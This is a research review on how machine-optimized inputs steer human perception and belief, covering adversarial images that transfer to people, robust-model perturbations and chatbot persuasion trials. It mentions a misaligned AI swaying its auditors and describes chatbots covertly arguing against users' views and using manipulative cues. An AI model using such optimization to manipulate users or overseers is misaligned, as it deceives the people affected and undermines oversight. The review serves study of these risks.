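# Evidence that machine-optimized inputs can steer human perception and belief

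## How an input is optimized against a person, and how the effect is measured

A machine-optimized input is an image, text, conversation or feed that a computer program selects by searching for high scores on a stated goal, such as getting a person to report seeing a cat, move toward supporting a policy or click on a post. Vision scientists build such inputs to find out how closely artificial neural networks resemble human sight. Political scientists test chatbots as campaigners, and companies that run feeds and advertising markets adjust what they show to keep users engaged. The results also matter for AI safety. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that an AI system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. Forecasts of superhuman persuasion have also given people a practical reason to measure how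 large the effects are now.

### The search

These efforts share one structure. There is a goal, a set of inputs that may vary, some source of feedback on how well an input serves the goal, and a procedure for moving from worse inputs to better ones. In symbols, the search looks for

x* = arg max f(x), with x in C,

where f(x) is the predicted response to input x and C is the set of inputs the experimenter allows. For an altered photograph, C holds every image within a fixed distance of the original, and that distance is the perturbation budget. For a chatbot, C might be the dozen replies that a language model has drafted for its next turn.

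An attacker who has a neural network's weights can calculate how much brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's score for "cat". These values make up the gradient, and the standard search procedure uses them to change the image so that the score rises. Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, an early test of such images on people. Researchers therefore use a proxy, a computer model that stands in for the person during the search. They search for an input that maximizes the proxy's prediction, then show it to people to test whether the prediction was right.

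### Adversarial perturbations and transfer

The method began with attacks on machines. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, show a picture of a vase of flowers that a network confidently classifies as a cat once a faint pattern resembling static is added across the whole picture. Such attacks can work even when no pixel changes by more than 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

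Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. Shifting every value by an amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the total can change a lot even when ε is small. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equal in size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of n, which makes it nearly 400 times weaker here. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are close enough to linear that one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient often changes the classification.

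Studies define the distance between images in different ways, so their budgets are not directly comparable. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it caps the total but not how the changes are distributed across the image. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 30 allows a shift of about 20 levels out of 255 in every value of a 224-by-224 color image, or a change from one extreme to the other in 900 values with the rest unchanged.

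An optimized input transfers if it also works on a system that the search did not use. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks from the start. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, perturbations computed for one small network caused 20.3% errors in another with fewer units, while stronger random noise caused none. Transfer improves when the search has to fool several networks at once, and Elsayed and colleagues treated the human visual system as one more network that the search had not used. Whether this would work was uncertain. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites findings that perturbations resemble one another across related network designs, but the brain differs greatly from these networks. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, and the visual cortex has far more feedback connections than forward ones.

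### Three sources of feedback

A proxy model with known gradients gives the most feedback for the least money. One calculation shows whether to raise or lower the value of every pixel, and the search can take as many steps as it needs before any person sees an image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used this method in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, with no human data in the search. However, the search maximizes the proxy's prediction, including its errors. Where the model and people disagree, an intensive search tends to end on inputs that score high on the model but lack the predicted effect on people.

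Persuasion researchers train a reward model on past human responses, because no existing network predicts how a sentence will change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would move, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, a language model then drafted 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a shallow search, and it gains little if the drafts resemble one another. The researchers suggest this may be why selection helped polished commercial models less than open ones.

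The third source is live human response. A platform can show two versions of a feed to different users, keep the one that drew more clicks, and repeat. This avoids relying on a proxy that could be wrong, but each comparison requires people and time. Suppose two messages differ by 2 points in their effect on a 0 to 100 opinion scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. A reliable test of which message is better needs about 1,600 people per message, by the usual rule for sample sizes. Platforms can easily collect clicks from that many people, but measuring changes in their beliefs takes much longer.

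Many persuasion trials involve hardly any search. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to argue from facts and evidence because that strategy had performed best in an earlier comparison of eight prompting strategies. The optimization therefore consisted of choosing among eight options. Trials like this measure the effect of asking a capable chatbot to persuade, but not how much a thorough search would add.

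### Reading the size of an effect

Image experiments mostly use forced choice, in which participants must pick from a fixed list of answers. The experimenter compares how often they pick the targeted answer with the rate expected from guessing, which is 50% for two options and about 11% for the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues offered. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical alterations of the same picture and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A rate above 50% is therefore evidence that the perturbation influenced participants' choices, but not that they saw a cat.

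Random guessing is sometimes the wrong baseline, because degrading an image also causes errors. For their control images, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but misaligns it with the image. They also ran trials in which neither answer was right, such as showing an airplane altered toward "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". Degradation alone would give people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat" in such a trial.

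Persuasion experiments usually ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people who met the persuader and a control group, in percentage points of the scale. Readers can easily mistake this for the percentage of people who changed sides, which can vary widely for the same average shift. If a chatbot moves 100 people from 20 to 30, the average rises by 10 points but nobody crosses the midpoint. If it moves them all from 45 to 55, the average rises by the same amount and everyone crosses. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety don't move, the average again rises by 10 points, and 10% change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report both measures for their 2026 experiments. AI conversation raised average agreement by 13.9 points over the control group in the first two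 studies, and among people who began opposed, 48% ended in support. The 48% is a raw share, not adjusted for people who would have changed sides anyway.

Other studies divide the difference by the standard deviation of the answers, so that results measured on different scales can be compared. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points.

The measured effect also depends on whom the average includes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' positions on universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Some users of such a system will give it few openings. An intention-to-treat estimate averages over everyone assigned to the treatment, whether or not it reached them. If a bot shifts the views of people who discuss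 the topic with it by 10 points, but only 200 of its 1,000 assigned users ever do, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. This is the right estimate of what deploying the bot would do. Analyzing only the 200 would also bias the comparison, since people who talk politics with a chatbot differ from those who don't.

Dropouts raise a related problem. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, at somewhat uneven rates across conditions. The main results held when the researchers replaced each missing opinion with the person's earlier one, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them.

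Control groups also differ. The 2026 experiments used a chat on a neutral topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group cards that already argued for one side, so they measured how much an AI conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, a comparison that is useful to political campaigns.

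### Seeing, attending, believing and doing

Asking people which category an image belongs to measures what they see, or at least which way their visual judgement leans. Clicks and viewing time, which platforms together call engagement, measure attention. Ratings of agreement with a statement measure belief, and signatures and payments measure action. An input can affect one of these without affecting another.

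*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into a "receive" step, which depends on attention, and an "accept" step, which depends on belief. An advertiser has to succeed at both, but survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they mostly measure acceptance.

There is direct evidence of a gap between belief and action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. Prompts to supply information about the issue were relatively effective at changing attitudes but had no such advantage in getting signatures. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar split in their health task, where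 participants chose between two fictitious food supplements. A model instructed to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards did, but neither measure of behaviour differed significantly between the groups.

The meaning of a point depends on the outcome being measured. One point is one person in a hundred when the outcome is signing a petition, and a hundredth of the scale when it is opinion. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where a point was one percent of a £1 bonus, AI raised giving by 21.3 points, or about 21 pence per person.

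### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these measures shows how the influence worked. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them or exploits their weaknesses. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a sound medical decision with a model that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

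Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure a model's use of manipulation separately from its effect on people. They checked the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. When explicitly instructed to use such cues, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies on public policy. When given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, it did so in 8.8%. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy questions, so the size of a shift in opinion is a poor guide to whether manipulation occurred.

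People can inspect a false claim presented as evidence and still have no means of rejecting it. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Four questions for any study

Readers can't tell much from a headline number unless they know what the researchers optimized, what feedback they used, what baseline they compared against, and how long the effect lasted. Four of the experiments above differ widely on these points.

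| Study | What was optimized | Feedback | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaziv and colleagues | Pixel changes within an ℓ2 budget | Gradients of a vision model | Guessing among nine categories; blends with real target images | Report straight after a 200-millisecond view |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Choice among 12 or 20 drafted replies | Reward model fitted to past conversations | Control group; same model without selection | 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month, in conversations without selection |
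| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Prompting strategy, chosen beforehand | Earlier experiments | Neutral chat; human persuaders | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | No automated search; instructions to argue covertly | None | Unmodified chatbot | 0.034 standard deviations at the end of eight weeks |

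## Image experiments guided by ordinary vision models

The first researchers to test whether adversarial perturbations transfer to people used ordinary image classifiers as proxies. These networks learn from labelled photographs without special training to resist such perturbations. In 2018 the common view was that perturbations computed on these networks had no effect on human vision, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. Experiments over the next five years found small but real effects.

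### Altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues started with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training and testing classifiers. They merged its narrow categories, such as single dog breeds, into six familiar ones, and paired cat with dog, spider with snake, and broccoli with cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that would make a classifier label it as the other member of its pair.

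At each step of the search, a program followed the gradient of ten networks' combined probability for the target category. No pixel value could end up more than 32 levels from the original on the 0 to 255 scale, a limit that allowed changes large enough for people to notice. In another version of the same study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) report that they kept only images that fooled all ten networks for the main comparison.

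The researchers gave each network an extra first layer that imitates the retina. It blurs the picture more with distance from the point of gaze, by an amount they calculated from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The search therefore gained nothing from fine detail near the edges that a person looking at the centre could not see.

They then tried the images on two networks that the search had not used. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and category. In the control, which flipped the perturbation upside down, the success rate was below 1.5%.

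Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a person looked at a central cross, saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw ten random high-contrast masks, patterns that cut short the brain's processing of the image, for 20 milliseconds each. The person then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The experiment kept the glimpse short because people with plenty of time make almost no mistakes on such photographs, which leaves nothing to measure. A short glimpse also leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act, which probably makes human vision work more like a network that passes signals in only one direction.

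People made more errors on the altered photographs than on the flipped controls. In a 2023 reanalysis of these data, Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was right, people chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes.

Those trials are the more important evidence, because the flipped control has a weakness. A perturbation computed for a photograph of a cat tends to fall on the parts that identify the cat, and the flipped version misses them. The unflipped version might therefore cause errors just by covering up the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues showed cat and dog images of this kind to 50 new participants without a time limit, and people still got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that covering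 may explain part of the original effect. It can't explain the bias in people's choices in the trials without a right answer, because those photographs contained nothing from either category to cover.

Another worry is that the search may sometimes have produced a picture that really does depict a dog, which would reveal no hidden weakness in human vision. Elsayed and colleagues show one picture of a cat, altered toward "dog", that looks like a dog however long one studies it. They also noticed that images became more dog-like as they added networks to the search. In most of their images, though, the original object was obvious to anyone with time to look.

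### Guessing what the machine reported

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had designed only for machines. Many were "fooling images", patterns that a search algorithm builds from scratch until a network confidently classifies them as a familiar object. One golden blob was classified as a bagel. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had described some of these patterns in 2015 as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Zhou and Firestone wanted to test that claim.

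The paper reports eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had given surprising answers and had to guess what those answers were. The first experiment showed 48 fooling images, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the other experiments, the paper mainly reports the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 91%.

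Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that such shares are easy to misread. In the two experiments that offered 48 labels for each of 48 images, a person guessing blindly would match the machine about once, so two matches counted as above-chance agreement. By this method, 45% of people guessing blindly would have counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants matched it on half or more of the images. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement for every experiment.

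| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
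| Patterns like television static: find the one that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures diverged widely for the digits. According to the blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, people mostly answered "8" whatever the machine's label was. When the post counted participants as agreeing with the machine only if their scores exceeded chance by more than sampling error, the share who agreed fell from 89% to 15%. In the first experiment, the share was still 81% under the same test.

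Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In one, they replaced the random alternative labels for ten of the fooling images with tempting ones. For a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", for instance, participants could also choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while a second group given random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the tempting ones.

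The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. A separate group of 100 people picked out the fooling images that looked most and least like their supposed category. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, though the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made new static-like images with a standard attack, and none produced agreement significantly above chance.

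For their last experiment, they selected 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, since an image that fools so many networks might also fool people. When the choices included tempting labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so selecting images that fool many networks did not help fool people in this case. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time.

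Firestone reviewed the paper for the journal eLife, which published his review with the reply from Dujmović and colleagues. He objected that he and Zhou had set out to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and that average agreement was still above chance in all eight of their experiments. He also called the choice of tempting labels close to circular, because researchers chose the labels that looked best to them and other people then agreed. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the images are not all uninterpretable. But they pointed out that the 2019 paper had gone further, with phrases such as "surprisingly universal agreement" and the suggestion that adversarial images share core visual features with the objects machines classify them as.

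The experiments support only the modest claim that many fooling images contain a colour, curve or texture that fits the machine's label, and that people can use it to reject a poor alternative. The circularity objection has some force, but the network had the same tempting labels available and did not choose them. The experiments don't show that anybody saw the labelled object, such as a bagel. Zhou and Firestone themselves compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one, and they doubted that people could decipher faint perturbations spread across a whole photograph.

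### Near-identical pairs with unlimited time

The 2023 study examined those faint perturbations, which are hard to test because the original object dominates what people see. If a photograph shows an omelette, people say "omelette", and any slight influence of the perturbation disappears. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem with their pairs of altered copies. Both copies show the same omelette, so the omelette can't affect which one people think looks more like a cat.

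A search against six networks produced the perturbations, which changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The largest limit was half of what Elsayed and colleagues had used. Participants worked at home on screens of different sizes, so the search had to find perturbations that still worked after the image was randomly rotated, shrunk and shifted. The images stayed on screen until the participant chose. Each participant answered 96 real questions and 8 with an obvious answer, included to catch inattentive participants.

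Three experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, used different pairs:

- **More or less of the same thing.** Both copies showed, say, a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. People chose the first 53% to 55% of the time, averaged over the four budgets.
- **Perturbation against its mirror image.** One copy carried a perturbation toward a new category and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The choice rate was 55% to 57%.
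- **Two different targets.** The networks reported one copy as, for example, a cat and the other as a truck, when the photograph showed neither. People chose the copy that matched the question 55% to 57% of the time.

Each design has a weakness that another one compensates for. An image can look more like a cat because it is sharper, which might explain the first result. In the second experiment, the unflipped perturbation distorted the picture more visibly, although a control test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third experiment is the most convincing, because participants saw the same pair whether the question was about cats or trucks. If they had preferred the sharper or the stranger copy, their choice would not have changed with the question. However, the question was odd, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

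The bias grew as larger pixel changes were allowed, and it appeared for every target category. It was still detectable when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels. At that limit, people in the third experiment chose the matching copy 52% of the time, while a network that the search had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. If every answer was either a pure guess or correctly determined by the perturbation, the perturbation determined 4% of people's answers and about 71% of the network's.

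### Why the perturbations influence people at all

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to higher-order statistics of natural images. These describe patterns across many pixels, such as a line that continues smoothly or a texture that stops at an object's edge. Low-order statistics include average brightness, contrast and how closely two neighbouring pixels tend to match. A classifier trained on millions of photographs learns many of the higher-order patterns because they help it tell objects apart, and the human visual system has presumably learned them too.

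The main rival explanation is that the networks are built like the brain. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image and build up from local detail, much as the visual cortex does. To test whether this resemblance mattered, the researchers trained a second type of model on the same data. Quite unlike the cortex, it uses self-attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other part from the start. The two types were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

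Perturbations from both types of model swayed people. The choice rates were 51.5% for the convolutional models and 52.5% for the self-attention models, a difference that could be due to chance. When people chose directly between an image from each, they picked the self-attention image 60 to 63% of the time. So a perturbation's effect on people doesn't depend on the model having a brain-like construction.

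The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object, and people tended to prefer the image in each pair with the stronger edges. The two sets of images did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, which counts against an explanation based on low-order image statistics. However, the correlation between edge strength and preference was only 0.16, so edges account for a small part of people's choices.

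This is an argument by elimination, and its conclusion can't be much more than probable, because the two types of model also shared their training data and the task of naming objects. No experiment altered the higher-order statistics while holding everything else fixed, either.

The effect is weak probably because ordinary classifiers are poor stand-ins for a person. They learn from still photographs, are trained only to name objects, and mostly lack the brain's feedback connections. Images optimized on robust models, which are better proxies, change people's answers far more often.

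### What a choice rate of 52% means

A choice rate pools thousands of answers from many people, so it describes a group. If the 96 questions were spread evenly over the four budgets, each participant answered 24 at the smallest budget. Of those 24, someone with a 52% chance of choosing the target each time would choose it about 12.5 times on average, and someone guessing would choose it 12 times. Telling these two people apart reliably would take about 4,900 answers from each, so the data can't show whether everyone leans slightly toward the target or a few people lean more.

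People could also still recognize the original objects. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even at the largest perturbation budget of 16 levels. The perturbation affects a decision only when the photograph itself gives no reason to choose either way, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. A reader who sees a politician's portrait in the news, for example, does not have a second, almost identical copy to compare it with.

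Veerabadran and colleagues still see a possible risk at scale, since a program can produce such images automatically and a tiny effect on each of millions of viewers could add up. They say an attack might make a politician's photograph seem more cat-like or dog-like, but leave open whether it could also make the politician seem more trustworthy. In their experiments, they only asked people about objects such as cats, bottles and trucks.

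## Image experiments guided by robust vision models

Researchers developed robust models to defend image classifiers against attack. A robust model classifies an image the same way after a small change, so an attacker has to make a larger change. These larger changes often look meaningful to people, which makes robust models much better proxies for human vision than ordinary classifiers.

### Adversarial training

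Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss on labelled images. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label y for image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the loss on the worst nearby version of each image instead:

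min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E stands for the average over the training images.

The inner maximization attacks the current network by projected gradient descent. A program moves the image a small step up the gradient of the loss, pulls it back to the nearest allowed image if it has left the budget, and repeats. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the correct label. For example, an altered photograph of a dog that the network misclassifies as "cat" becomes a training example labelled "dog". Training is slow because the program has to repeat the attack for every batch of images. It took Gaziv and colleagues about eight days on four high-end graphics processors.

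### Why the perturbations look meaningful

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the effect of this training with a toy problem in which a classifier has to tell two classes apart. One feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, and each leans toward the right class by only 0.03 standard deviations. A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training favours them. But if an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 standard deviations toward the wrong class, they all lean the wrong way and the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but it keeps that accuracy under attack because the same shift is too small to reverse the feature.

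Adversarial training pushes a network toward strong features but somewhat lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. In a photograph, a strong feature might be the shape of an ear or a muzzle, which people also use. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of both kinds of network and found that those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. When attacks on robust networks were allowed to change an image much more than in training, the resulting images often looked like members of another class.

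Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use geometry to explain why robust models have gradients that make sense to people. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and most steps out of that region just add static. The researchers proved that, for small changes, a model that mostly ignores such steps has gradients that lie mostly along the region, so following the gradient turns one plausible picture into another. They also report that gradients match human perception best at a middle level of robustness, and less well when robustness is weak or excessive. Training for meaningful gradients can also increase robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients, and the classifiers became more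 resistant to attack.

### Changing what people report

Gaziv and colleagues compared one ordinary and three robust versions of the same network design, with the robust versions trained using ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each version to alter photographs of animals from nine categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They optimized some changes only to move the model away from the correct category, and others to move it toward one of the other eight.

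The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each trial showed an image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then nine labelled buttons with no time limit. The trials had no masks, unlike those of Elsayed and colleagues.

At a budget of 30, images from the model with a training budget of 3 led people to report something other than the original category about 90% of the time. Images from the ordinary model had almost no effect at the same budget. Random noise also had almost no effect, raising the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

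When the search aimed for a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time. On unaltered photographs, 11.6% of answers were wrong, so if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would get about 1.5% of answers. The search therefore moved people further than a comparison with random guessing (11% for nine options) suggests, because people can usually recognize what an unaltered photograph shows.

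In a follow-up at a budget of 20, the effect was about as strong when people saw the image for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200. The effect also held for photographs from outside the original set. People chose the target 51% of the time when the same kinds of animals came from a different image collection, and 55% of the time when the search began from arbitrary pictures taken from the internet and social media. The method also worked, though less well on average, for new targets such as koalas and lobsters. For these, the search matched the model's average internal response to 60 example images.

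People are still less sensitive to these perturbations than the models are. To compare them fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the images on a second network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. The search could not use this network's gradients, just as it could not use a person's. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did to reach the same error rate.

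The amount of adversarial training also mattered. The model with a training budget of 1 was a worse proxy than the one with 3, and raising the budget to 10 made the perturbations slightly less effective. These results are consistent with an intermediate level of robustness working best, but three budgets are too few to locate that level.

### How large is a budget of 30?

A budget of 30 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077 of the full range, equivalent to changing every value by about 20 of 255 levels. The same calculation puts the study's other distances on a common scale.

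| ℓ2 distance | Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Training budget of the best proxy |
| 9 | 6 | People choose the target more than 10% of the time, with the best proxy |
| 30 | 20 | People choose the target about 60% of the time, with the best proxy |
| 47 | 31 | People choose the target more than 10% of the time, with simple blending |
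| 132 | 87 | Median distance between two natural images |
| 388 | 255 | Black image to white image |

A budget of 30 is therefore ten times the training budget but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. The largest perturbation that Veerabadran and colleagues allowed, a change of 16 levels in every value, is not much smaller, with an ℓ2 norm of about 24 on an image of this size. The choice of proxy thus seems to matter more than the budget, although the two studies gave people different tasks.

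The search can concentrate its changes in one area, where they can be larger than the average. If it changes each value there by a quarter of the full range, about 64 levels, a budget of 30 covers 14,400 values. With three colour values per pixel, that is 4,800 pixels, or a square of about 69 by 69. Such a square is nearly a tenth of the picture and could be enough to redraw a dog's face.

One objection is that the search may simply repaint part of the picture, so people who answer "cat" are correctly describing what is now there. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly cites the experiment as a sign that attacks on images of this size create "invalid data", meaning altered images that no longer fit their original label.

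As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real picture from the target category, stopping when the change reached the budget. At a budget of 30, a blend typically moved 23% of the way from the original photograph to the target picture, and people chose the target category no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. Blending needed a budget of 47 to raise target choices above 10%, compared with 9 for changes guided by the best robust model.

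The control shows that a change of this size is not enough by itself, and that the model identifies the changes that matter. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the model is simply repainting the dog as a cat, because a blend uses much of the allowed change on the background, which an artist would not need to alter. The study did not include a stricter control in which an artist turns the dog into a cat within the same limit.

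Two of the study's other results support the repainting view. The effect lasted when people had longer to look, as expected if the picture contained features of the new animal. And when the search began from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than when it began from a photograph. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so the search must have produced something recognizable, though the results for some categories were unconvincing.

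The experiment is therefore weak evidence that human vision has a hidden flaw like the one in ordinary networks, which fail on image changes so small that people hardly react to them. But it strongly supports the conclusion that people's reports depend on a small part of what is in a picture, and that a robust model can find that part without any human data. This could matter to someone who never sees the original picture. Participants only named categories, so the study can't show whether they noticed that the images had been altered.

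In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues applied the approach to neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

### Making images easier to recognize

The same search can help people give the right answer. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to raise a robust model's score for the correct category. They showed 62 people photographs of animals from 16 categories for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy was 75% on the original photographs and up to 84% on those altered with a perturbation budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting changed the pixels more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

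The researchers then used the method to teach beginners to tell apart four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. During training, one group saw images that a robust model had selected as easy and altered to exaggerate the features of their category. The alterations shrank and the images became harder as training went on. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered images. Both groups then took a test on new, unaltered images.

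Test accuracy rose from 47% to 60% for moths and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions, where guessing would give 25%. The margin above chance grew by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Training also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of images. Altering the images without selecting easy ones produced most of the gain in accuracy, and adding the selection step did not improve it significantly further.

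In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, an optimized image affected people's answers about that image, while in the study by Talbot and colleagues, optimized images changed how people judged unaltered ones. Talbot and colleagues tested people at the end of the same session, so the study can't show how long the learning lasts. People could also learn the wrong thing from a bad proxy. The researchers noticed that strong alterations made benign moles all look like smooth blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. They also warn that their skin images came mostly from pale-skinned patients, so the model might lead learners to expect melanoma to look as it does on light skin.

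### Images tailored to individual people

Group averages don't show whether a search could exploit differences between people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used ordinary rather than robust classifiers, and kept the images plausible by generating them with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the program adjusted the image slightly toward a point where one classifier labeled it, say, "3" and another labeled it "7", or where a single classifier rated the two about equally likely.

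The resulting images divided people as well. The researchers collected 116,715 answers from 246 participants on nearly 20,000 images. For almost 80% of the images, people mostly chose one or both of the intended digits. The method worked best for pairs that look alike in handwriting, such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, and almost never worked for 1 and 8.

Training the classifiers on the pooled answers raised their accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 20%. Further training on each participant's own answers added about 5% and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. In a similar test with photographs of animals, the gain from this individual training was about 2%.

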